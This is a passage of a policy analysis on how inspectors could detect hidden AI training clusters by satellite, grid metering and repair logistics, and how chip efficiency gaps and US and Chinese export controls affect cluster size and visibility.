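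Only covert operators would need to hide the building itself, and they are still hypothetical. The evidence therefore comes from tests on known sites and from calculations.

### What satellites can find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the threshold for detection by satellite at about 10 MW, based on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every test site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

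Four misses are a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 MW. If there were 20, finding all of them would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14%. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

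There is a physical reason to expect a threshold of roughly this size, because cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5–10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers looks odd beside a building that small, since only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with the kind of air conditioning that 43% of US commercial buildings have.

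Recognising a data center in an image is easier than finding it in the first place. By November 2025, Epoch AI's public search had covered about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI warned that many sites below 100 MW could be missing. The researchers were looking for the largest sites first, so these gaps don't reflect a physical limit on detection. But the 10 MW threshold applies only if somebody examines the right image, and a nationwide search also produces false alarms.

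Deliberate concealment makes detection even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. To finish in 100 days, the reference run needs about 33,000 H100-equivalents, which is within that range.

### How much computing power fits below the threshold?

If an observer finds every site above a certain power and none below it, the most computing capacity that one site can hide is

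hidden capacity = power threshold ÷ power per H100-equivalent

Hidden capacity is therefore inversely proportional to the power needed per FLOP. If a chip needs twice as much power per FLOP, half as much capacity can be hidden, whatever the threshold. The table applies this to 10 MW of IT power, assuming 16-bit training at 35% utilisation.

| System | H100-equivalents in 10 MW | Training in 100 days (FLOP) | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
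|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 12,500 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 270 days |
| H100 | 7,800 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 430 days |
| Ascend 910C | 5,400 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 620 days |
| A100 | 3,900 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 860 days |
| Atlas 950 | 2,800–4,700 | 0.8–1.4 × 10^25 | 710–1,200 days |
| H20 | 1,500–2,050 | 0.5–0.6 × 10^25 | 1,630–2,180 days |

The H100, A100 and H20 rows count only the servers' power. Adding 10% for the network would lower their capacity by about 9%. If the threshold applies to facility power instead of IT power, the capacity in every row falls by roughly 10–30%, depending on the cooling, but the ratios between rows change little.

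Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 MW as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is reasonable for H100s, but treaty drafters who used the figure for all chips would misjudge what inspectors can detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 8 MW with GB200s and 18 MW with 910Cs.

The gap widens if the GB200 site uses lower precision. A 10 MW GB200 site that trains in FP8 could do 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, 4.6 times as much as a 910C site, which has to train at 16 bits. If the 910C site reached only 25% utilisation, it would do 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as the A100 site at 35%.

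For any particular run, though, the extra size affects detection only if the observer's detection threshold lies between the two cluster sizes. The reference run draws 27 MW on GB200s and 62 MW on 910Cs, so an observer with a 10 MW threshold would find both clusters, and one with a 100 MW threshold would miss both. With a 10 MW threshold and 100 days of training, the observer would find the 910C cluster but miss the GB200 cluster only for runs between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Frontier training compute is currently growing fivefold a year, so this range covers about six months of growth.

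### Training for longer

An operator that must stay below 10 MW could still finish the reference run by taking longer. On 910Cs it would need 620 days, about a year longer than on GB200s. The 910Cs' lower energy efficiency would lengthen the run, but the two sites would look about equally large from above.

The operator can't extend the run indefinitely, because a rival that starts later with better chips and methods will eventually overtake it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a simple formula for the longest run worth starting:

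longest run = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware value + growth in algorithmic efficiency + growth in spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. Parshall gives today's yearly multiples as 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which put the limit at about 4.5 months. Under a treaty that slowed progress to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, the limit would be about 740 days, or 24 months.

At today's pace, a 10 MW site could therefore complete only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP on GB200s or 2.2 × 10^25 on 910Cs before the run stopped being worthwhile, so neither could finish the reference run. Under the treaty, the GB200s would finish well over a year before the limit and the 910Cs four months before it. The A100s would exceed the limit by four months, as would the 910Cs if their utilisation fell to 25%.

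A treaty thus gives inefficient chips more time to catch up, and it also gives operators the strongest reason to hide. The 740-day limit isn't strict, because a covert operator might still value a late model if everyone else obeyed the treaty.

### Dividing the run among sites

The operator could also split the reference run across several sites. To finish in 100 days without exceeding 10 MW at any site, it would need three sites with GB200s, five with H100s, seven with 910Cs or nine with A100s.

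Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) shows how this can work. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. The groups send pieces of their updated parameters to a central synchroniser, which combines them and returns the result. It waits only until enough groups have sent theirs, so a slow or broken group doesn't hold up the others. In Google's tests, dense and mixture-of-experts models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

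The experiments used only thousands of real chips and simulated the failures of much larger clusters. In a simulation of 150,000 chips, dividing them into 16 groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 88% to 99%. As a rule of thumb, a run divided into equal groups loses as much time as an undivided run the size of one group.

This could help Ascend operators more than Nvidia operators, because their clusters contain more parts that can fail. In the earlier example, a single Ascend cluster lost 16% of its time to hardware failures. By Google's rule of thumb, the loss would fall to about 2% if the operator divided the chips among seven sites. Dividing a GB200 cluster among three sites would reduce its loss from 5% to just under 2%.

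*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that splitting training across sites could, perhaps within a decade, undermine oversight that depends on seeing one large cluster. The paper also says it is still unclear whether training with little communication between sites can keep up with the frontier.

Dividing a run doesn't remove the power penalty, since every additional site is another chance of discovery. If an observer finds each site with independent probability p, the probability of finding at least one of n sites is

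1 − (1 − p)^n

If the observer has a 10% chance of finding each site, the chance of finding at least one is 27% for the three GB200 sites and 52% for the seven Ascend sites. The advantage from the extra sites could be larger or smaller than this, because sites with the same design and suppliers aren't independent. The sites would also have to be separate. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center, so seven neighbouring 9 MW halls would appear in its directory as a single large site.

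Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a larger run on 100,000 H100s, divided among 20 sites of 5,000. They think a state could probably hide each site, because it would need only about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. They also think a state determined to break an agreement would accept a 30% increase in cost to divide the run.

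With 910Cs, a site of the same computing capacity would hold about 6,300 chips and draw 9.2 MW of IT power. Cooling and other overheads could raise the total to 10–13 MW. A GB200 site would draw 4 MW. Both the 6 MW and the 9.2 MW site fall in the gap in Clymer's sample, so his test provides little evidence on whether satellites would find either.

If the operator instead kept every site at the same power as Scher and Thiergart's H100 sites, it would need 29 sites with 910Cs or 13 with GB200s. A state that can hide 20 sites can probably hide 29, so the larger number doesn't refute their argument. But more sites require more buildings, grid connections and staff, any of which could reveal the operation.

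### Searching the power grid

Parshall's method is to look for electricity use instead of buildings. It assumes the authorities can trust their meters, so it suits a government searching for a private operator on its own territory. A state that hid its own cluster would also control the grid data. The figures are for the United States and leave out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

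The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100s, the limit for unregistered clusters in one proposed treaty. It draws about 26 kW including cooling, roughly as much as 20 American households. That is too much for an ordinary home, so the site would have to be a commercial or industrial electricity customer.

The first test uses a customer's average load and load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. Most businesses use much less power at night, so their load factor is around 0.5. A training cluster runs continuously, so its load factor is close to 1. Of 5.9 million US commercial buildings, about 943,000 average more than 25 kW. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging over 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Inspectors could visit the few customers with both a high average load and a high load factor.

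Utilities can also compare meters at different levels of the grid. The power entering a line equals the power its customers use, plus losses, so any remaining difference points to an unmetered load. In data from the Caltech campus, this comparison left 3.6–5.3 kW of noise, so a 26 kW load switching on would stand out even during the day.

A utility has found hidden loads of this size before. Illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing an estimated 20–40 kW. BC Hydro used grid measurements to help locate the sites and cut the theft by over 80%.

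Detection is harder if the cluster shares a meter with a larger customer. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, since the extra load would otherwise be noticeable. This limits the number of possible hosts, and inspectors can visit a random sample of them. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the table shows how many visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years.

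| Size of each site | Power per site | Possible US hosts | Sites needed | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 26 kW | 235,000 | 131 | 2,649 |
| 128 H100s | 0.2 MW | about 21,000 | 18 | 1,627 |
| 2,048 H100s | 3.3 MW | under 1,000 | 1 | 329 |

The middle host count follows from Parshall's inspection numbers. An operator can hide small sites in far more places, but needs so many sites that inspectors don't have to search most of the hosts. For 131 sites, they need to visit only 2.3% of hosts over two years. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency OSHA carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

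Parshall's calculation uses H100s but adapts easily to the 910C. With the same allowances for cooling and actual power draw, a site with 16 H100-equivalents would use about 38 kW, so its host would need a load of 190 kW instead of 130 kW. The number of suitable hosts falls roughly in proportion as the required load rises, which leaves about 160,000. Parshall also assumes training in FP8, which the 910C lacks, so a 910C cluster would need twice as many sites, or about 260.

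Inspectors would then need only about 900 visits a year, a third as many as for H100s. Air-cooled B200 servers would raise the number to over 4,000, because each server draws about 18 kW and supplies slightly more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Here the inefficient chip makes detection easier, because the operator needs more sites and has fewer hosts to choose from.

The extra size helps inspectors most with smaller runs, where Parshall's method is weakest. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 sites with 16 H100s each, and finding one takes about 24,000 inspections a year. With 910Cs, it would take about 9,000.

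At the other extreme, Parshall calculates that one site with 20,000 H100s could complete 10^27 FLOP in two years. It would draw 32 MW, and only about fifty US industrial sites use enough power to host it, mostly refineries, smelters, chip factories and similar plants that already report their activity in detail. The same run on 910Cs would draw about 93 MW and need a host site that uses around 470 MW, which would rule out most of those fifty. China has far more heavy industry, so a search there would probably start with more candidate sites.

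These inspection numbers are optimistic in some respects. They rest on the assumptions that an inspector who visits the cluster's site always finds it, and that the operator picks a host at random from all those large enough. If the operator favoured the largest hosts, Parshall's figure for 10^26 FLOP on H100s would rise from 2,649 to 6,748 inspections a year.

### More people and more repairs

States have other ways to look for hidden clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to six main layers of verification. Three of those layers depend on people: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies.

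For these methods, the number of chips may matter more than the cluster's power use. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year. At that rate, the reference run would need about 230 repairs in 100 days on GB200s and 720 on 910Cs. The 910C figure could be higher, since the repair rate comes from Nvidia servers and Huawei's system has more optical parts.

More repairs don't necessarily require more technicians who know what the cluster is training, since one team could handle many repairs and few of its members would need to know. But the operator would need more spare parts, deliveries and people with access to the buildings. Unlike cooling equipment, these leave traces even if each building is below the satellite threshold.

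### Do older and Chinese chips look more ordinary?

An AI site stands out partly because it has a lot of cooling for its floor area. At the rack spacing used for the earlier floor areas, GB200s give off about 61 kW of heat per square metre, compared with 15 kW for 910Cs and 11 kW for A100s. A hall full of older chips therefore looks more like an ordinary server hall with a fairly large cooling plant.

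Huawei's air-cooled Atlas 850E, which can link up to 96 chips, fits into standard racks in existing halls, according to 陶. If a cluster is installed this way, satellite images may show no construction.

A 62 MW Ascend cluster may look like an ordinary 62 MW data center, but it won't look like a warehouse. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. A site with more power generally needs more of all three, however dense its racks are.

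So the hard part for an observer is often deciding which data center to examine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The count for the larger sites is probably too low, partly because it omits facilities in China. Other large users of constant power are also candidates, including 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

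These counts suggest, roughly, that using 2.3 times as much power reduces the number of data centers of at least that size by a factor of about 1.8, which leaves an observer fewer candidates to check. But Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI. If the observer can no longer tell AI halls from the rest, the list of candidates grows about fivefold. The increase is probably smaller today because AI's share has risen, but it could easily still outweigh the 1.8-fold reduction.

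Once a cluster is large enough to be recognisable as a data center, how ordinary it looks therefore probably matters more than its size to an observer with only satellite images. However, Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could also make the cooling of newer AI chips look fairly ordinary. If they are right, GB200 sites would be hard to distinguish too, and clusters of older chips would be larger without looking much more ordinary.

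The number of lawful Ascend sites also makes a hidden cluster harder to identify. 陶 reports that customers had deployed more than 750 CloudMatrix-type systems across over 20 industries by August 2026. At 559 kW each, they draw about 420 MW in total. The reference run would need only 110 such systems, so even an observer who recognised every Ascend hall would still have to work out which ones were being used to break an agreement.

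Thermal images could make a cluster's extra size more helpful in finding it. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, released one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows activity at a large data center in Rockdale, Texas. However, that site mines bitcoin, and heat alone doesn't reveal what the machines are calculating.

The extra size matters most in two situations. The first is near the threshold, where the extra power draw can change what cooling a site needs. A cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents draws 4 MW with GB200s, which is too little for cooling towers to make sense, but 9 MW with 910Cs and 13 MW with A100s. The second is when inspectors can use meter data or enter buildings. Looking ordinary then does little to hide a cluster, and a larger power draw shortens the list of places to visit. There are a few hundred to a little over a thousand known data centers above 10 MW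 worldwide, so inspectors with access could plausibly visit all of them. Below 1 MW there are too many candidates to visit, and a cluster on any of these chips could pass for ordinary commercial equipment.

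## Will the efficiency gap grow or shrink?

The gap will probably grow for 8-bit training, where Nvidia's new Rubin chips are about twice as efficient as its previous generation. At 16 bits, neither Nvidia's nor Huawei's newest system is clearly more efficient than its predecessor. The power needed to reach a fixed level of AI capability is falling on every kind of chip because training methods are improving. If they improve threefold a year, an Ascend cluster of about 7 MW could match today's 62 MW reference run by the end of 2028.

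### The gap per chip

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 is about 7 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, and that the gap will reach 17.5 times in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, projects that the gap will grow from 5 times in late 2025 to 17 times by the second half of 2027.

The starting points differ because Epoch AI and McGuire use different measures. Epoch AI compares FP4 speeds, 13.5 PFLOP/s against 2 PFLOP/s. McGuire uses total processing performance, the measure in the export rules, and starts from the 910C. The 910C scores about 12,500 on that measure and the newer 950 only 8,000, so part of the widening probably comes from this drop in Huawei's scores.

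Both estimates predate Huawei's announcement of September 2026. Huawei now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). That is three quarters and one quarter ahead of the old schedule, as 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, points out. The speeds for the 960 and later chips come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026):

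| Chip | Launch | FP8 (PFLOP/s) | FP4 (PFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 960DT | early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 |

The 960DT's speeds match those Tom's Hardware reported from Huawei's 2025 roadmap, so only its date has changed. The 960PR did get faster, with an FP4 speed double what observers expected, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

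Epoch AI's figure of 17.5 matches the ratio between a Rubin chip's 35 PFLOP/s in FP4 and the 2 PFLOP/s of Huawei's 950. Rubin would be only about nine times as fast as the 960DT, in both FP4 and FP8. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, the estimates of 17 therefore look too high for the best chips on sale in late 2027. They may still be right for most of the chips in use, because 董 reports that the air-cooled 960 SuperPoDs won't go on sale until the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled ones until the fourth.

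### Why the gap per watt is smaller

A chip can get faster because it does more computation per watt or because it contains more silicon and draws more power. Only the first reduces the power a cluster needs for a given amount of computation. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 in FP8 but draws 1.9 times as much power per chip, so it does about 1.8 times as much computation per watt.

| Comparison | Speed ratio per chip | Power ratio per chip | Gap per watt |
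|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 and Ascend 950, BF16 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Rubin and Ascend 950, BF16 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| GB200 and Ascend 950, FP8 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Rubin and Ascend 950, FP8 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

In FP8, the gap per chip grows 3.5-fold from one Nvidia generation to the next, while the gap per watt grows 1.8-fold. In BF16, the gap per watt shrinks slightly. The table uses 600 watts for the 950, which may be too low for the version meant for training. A higher wattage would raise every number in the last column by the same proportion.

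The gap is larger for whole systems. The reference run in FP8 needs 38–63 MW on the Atlas 950 and about 6.5 MW on Rubin racks, including the same 10% allowance for other equipment as the GB200 baseline. The Atlas 950 therefore needs six to ten times as much power as Rubin, compared with three to five times as much as the GB200.

Nvidia claims a much bigger improvement. Its figure, cited by Epoch AI, is that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200. Rated speeds and server power account for a factor of only about 2.0 in FP8 and FP4. The rest must come from things that rated speed leaves out, such as software or Rubin's faster memory, which matters most for inference. Nvidia also projects that training a very large model will take a quarter as many GPUs on Rubin as on Blackwell, which works out to about 2.3 times the performance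 per watt. For training, a factor of 2.0 to 2.3 is more believable than 5.4.

### Where Huawei's extra speed will come from

Huawei plans to raise its chips' speed mostly by putting more silicon in each package. The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, according to Epoch AI, and the 970 will probably use one that is only about 20% denser. Yet the 970's planned FP8 speed is 3.6 times the 950's. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors, the 970 needs three times as much compute silicon as the 950, or about 2,400 mm² instead of 800 mm².

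Three times the silicon on a similar process would draw roughly three times the power. Efficiency would then rise by only about 20% between Huawei's 950 and 970 chips, over more than two years. Huawei could do better by running the extra silicon at a lower clock speed and voltage, which saves energy on each operation. But it would then need even more silicon to deliver the same performance, and larger packages are harder to make without defects.

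Better optics will save some power too. The 960 SuperPoD joins 4,096 chips with optical units mounted close to the processors, called near-packaged optics. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that 5,500 of these units replace 40,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kW. (董 gives 48,000 modules and the same saving.) The saving is about 134 watts per chip. The reference run in FP8 would need about four such systems, so the new optics would save roughly 2.3 MW. The same run needs at least 38 MW on 950s.

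The 960DT's memory may help more than its optics do. The chip has 2.4 times the 950DT's memory bandwidth but only twice its arithmetic speed, so its arithmetic units should spend a little less time waiting for data.

Nvidia will gain from a better process as well as larger packages. Its Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will use a 1.6-nanometre-class process from TSMC. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. Feynman will also reportedly stack two layers of logic. The denser process and the stacking would together give it over 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, nearly four times the 137 million of SMIC's next process.

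That fourfold lead in density won't become a fourfold lead in efficiency. A second layer doubles the number of transistors per square millimetre, but each one still needs power. Stacking saves energy mainly by shortening the wires between transistors.

### Huawei's plan to stack logic

Huawei's version of stacking, called LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two dies that are bonded together, so that some signals travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the chip. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, in 2030, two years after Nvidia's Feynman. Until then, Huawei will gain experience with the technique on its Kirin smartphone chips.

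Huawei reports that the first folded Kirin chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. If an Ascend chip used 41% less power at the same speed, it would be 1.7 times as efficient, which would offset a good part of the current efficiency penalty.

The saving probably wouldn't carry over in full. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend chip hundreds, so heat trapped between the layers is a much bigger problem for the Ascend. Defects would also waste far more chips. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, both dies would work in about half of Kirin pairs, but in only about 1% of pairs of 800 mm² dies. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid some of this waste, but it wouldn't make large dies easier to produce. Epoch AI expects that even if Huawei reaches the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031,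 its chips will be less power-efficient than chips made on such a process.

The gap in performance per watt will probably widen until at least 2030. For example, if Nvidia's efficiency rises 40% a year for the next two years and Huawei's rises 20% in total over the same period, a power penalty of 2.3 would grow to about 3.8.

Nvidia's plans could slip, however. Its denser Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly moved to 2028, and Epoch AI thinks the chip may be no faster than Rubin. Huawei's software could also improve quickly, because Chinese developers who are short of chips have a strong incentive to help find and fix its faults. Raising utilisation on Ascend from 25% to 35% would reduce a cluster's power use as much as a 40% improvement in the chip's efficiency would.

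### The penalty in years

Leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and its more recent overview, *AI energy use*. At that rate, a developer who can always buy the newest chips can halve the power needed for the same training run about every two years.

This makes it possible to express a power penalty as a delay:

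years of progress = ln(power penalty) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency multiple)

| Yearly efficiency multiple | Penalty of 2.3 | Penalty of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 (AI supercomputers, 2019–2025) | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 1.4 (leading chips) | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.6 (including the move to FP8) | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |

The middle row is the best estimate for training at a fixed precision. By that estimate, a CloudMatrix cluster is about as large as one an unrestricted developer would have built for the same training run two and a half years before the GB200. This is consistent with the earlier chip comparison, which placed the CloudMatrix between Nvidia's A100 (2020) and H100 (2022).

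The last row counts lower precision as progress. Efficiency improved 14-fold in the six years from A100s at 16 bits to Rubin in FP8, or a little under 1.6-fold a year. But against a GB200 cluster that trains in FP8, the 910C's penalty is 4.6, which equals about 3.2 years of progress even at this faster rate.

These delays in efficiency don't mean that Chinese models are equally far behind, because a developer with enough chips and electricity can build the larger cluster today.

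Rubin's lack of improvement at 16 bits suggests that steady progress isn't guaranteed either. If future gains come mostly from shorter number formats, the delay will depend on how far developers can lower precision without harming their models, and on whether Huawei's chips support the formats they choose.

### The same capability in 2028

Better training methods shrink clusters faster than better chips do. Parshall estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so reaching the same capability takes a third as much computation after one year and a ninth as much after two.

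Suppose a developer completes the reference run at the end of 2026 and another wants to match the resulting model at the end of 2028. The second developer needs about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. With the same 100 days and the same hardware, the clusters would be:

| System | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 27 MW | 3.0 MW |
| CloudMatrix at 35% utilisation | 62 MW | 6.9 MW |
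| CloudMatrix at 25% utilisation | 87 MW | 9.7 MW |

The CloudMatrix cluster at 35% utilisation would shrink from 1,760 racks to about 200. A 20% more efficient successor would cut the cluster's power draw further, to 5.7 MW.

The ratio between the GB200 and the CloudMatrix stays at 2.3, but it matters less to an observer who can find sites above 10 MW, because both clusters are well above that threshold in 2026 and below it in 2028. Only the poorly tuned Ascend cluster would still be close to 10 MW in 2028.

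This result depends on the pace of research. The 62 MW cluster falls below 10 MW within two years only if training methods improve at least 2.5-fold a year. If they improved twofold a year, it would still need 15.5 MW. Under Parshall's treaty scenario, with gains of 50% a year, it would need 28 MW and the GB200 cluster 12 MW, so an observer could still find both. A treaty that slows research therefore keeps clusters detectable for longer. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying an AI agreement, partly because a fixed limit on training FLOP permits more capable models every year.

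Frontier runs, by contrast, are growing. McGuire estimates that their training compute increases 4.2-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates fivefold. At those rates, the largest runs would grow from the 10^27 FLOP of GPT-6 Astra to 1.8–2.5 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. Finishing a run of that size in 100 days at 16-bit precision would take 11–16 gigawatts on CloudMatrix systems or 5–7 gigawatts on GB200s.

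Developers would surely use newer chips, lower precision or longer runs instead. But even the largest sites would struggle to supply that much power to Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would grow from 1.2 gigawatts today to about 6.6 by the end of 2028. The efficiency gap will therefore matter most to Chinese developers trying to keep up with the frontier, whose sites will be far too large to hide. A covert operator that needs only 2026 capabilities could fit its cluster into smaller and smaller buildings, even with Huawei's chips.

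## How do chip controls affect the size and visibility of clusters?

Chip controls make Chinese clusters larger because they leave developers with chips that need more power for the same training run. They also push developers towards Huawei's chips, which don't appear in Western companies' sales records. But smuggling keeps clusters compact by bringing in the newest Nvidia chips. For the largest runs, the number of chips matters more than the size of the site. The reference run would take about 4% of the computing capacity Huawei will produce in 2026, and a run 50 times larger would take nearly two years of production at that rate.

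### What the United States allows

Limits on chip sales determine whether a Chinese developer can buy Nvidia hardware. Controls on chipmaking equipment keep Huawei's chips inefficient, and controls on memory restrict how many chips Huawei can make.

The limits on chip sales depend mainly on total processing performance (TPP, or speed times bit length), which Nvidia kept low in the H20. Since 2023, any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China, which the United States normally refused. In January 2026 it relaxed this policy for Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. According to the Federal Register (2026), officials now decide case by case on licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies for case-by-case review with a TPP of about 15,800, but the B200's TPP of 36,000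 is too high.

An exporter can get a license to ship a chip to China only if the chip is already on sale in the United States and shipments to China don't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent US laboratory must test samples. The exporter must also list remote users from China and several other countries, so a licensed sale leaves a fairly detailed record of who will use the chips.

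The H200 has the same arithmetic speed and power rating as the H100, so an H200 cluster would need about 47 MW of IT power, including the network, for the reference run. That is three-quarters of what the run would need on Huawei's CloudMatrix and roughly a quarter of what it would need on H20s.

For now, though, Nvidia sells neither chip to China. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But in November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data center revenue from China, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The H20 is also a Hopper chip, so the halt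 presumably covers it. The H20 would have trouble meeting the January conditions anyway, because Nvidia designed it for China and not for American customers.

The controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) date from December 2024, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule also covers HBM that foreign companies make with American technology, so it applies to the South Korean producers Samsung and SK Hynix.

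Epoch AI finds that the equipment controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding stacked logic dies together. This gap could matter later because Huawei wants to stack dies to make up for SMIC's less advanced process. At Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding tool, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Tools for etching and filling the vertical connections face more restrictions, but they matter most for stacks of three or more layers.

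### Data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies

Until recently, a Chinese company could rent a cluster in Malaysia even if it wasn't allowed to import the chips. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. It was harder for a Chinese company to build its own site abroad. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they are, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), though it let "bona fide operators" keep using chips they already had.

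The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the rules on renting chips on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that already serves such customers has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. American companies are exempt from that last requirement if they report their shipments.

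"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 300 GB200s, which draw roughly 0.6–1.1 MW of IT power. In 100 days, 760 H100s could do about 2% of the reference run. This is far below the 10 MW at which satellites can reliably detect a site, so the rule depends on data centers and chip sellers checking their customers.

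The threshold applies to the combined total across all sites in a linked network, so a customer can't avoid it by renting 500 H100s in each of ten connected data centers. The customer could still rent from unconnected providers that don't know about each other.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that users see. A company like ByteDance needs many chips for this work, and the same chips could train a language model at other times. The two uses would look much alike from outside, so an inspector would need the host's records of what ran to tell them apart.

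### China's limits on foreign chips

Beijing restricts imports too. About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong because China hasn't approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that cites two unnamed people. Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each. The report also mentions an earlier account that China could approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training, while officials want companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

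Hong Kong is probably where Chinese companies can use H200 chips under both US and Chinese rules. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China, so an export licence can cover it, but presumes that licences will be denied for Chinese companies' sites in most other places. China reportedly makes companies keep most of their allowance off the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company.

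The arrangement makes the chips hard to use. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that Hong Kong can't power them. At the H100's server power rating, plus 10% for networking, 600,000 H200s would draw about 840 MW, or over 1 GW with cooling, which is around a fifth of Hong Kong's average electricity demand.

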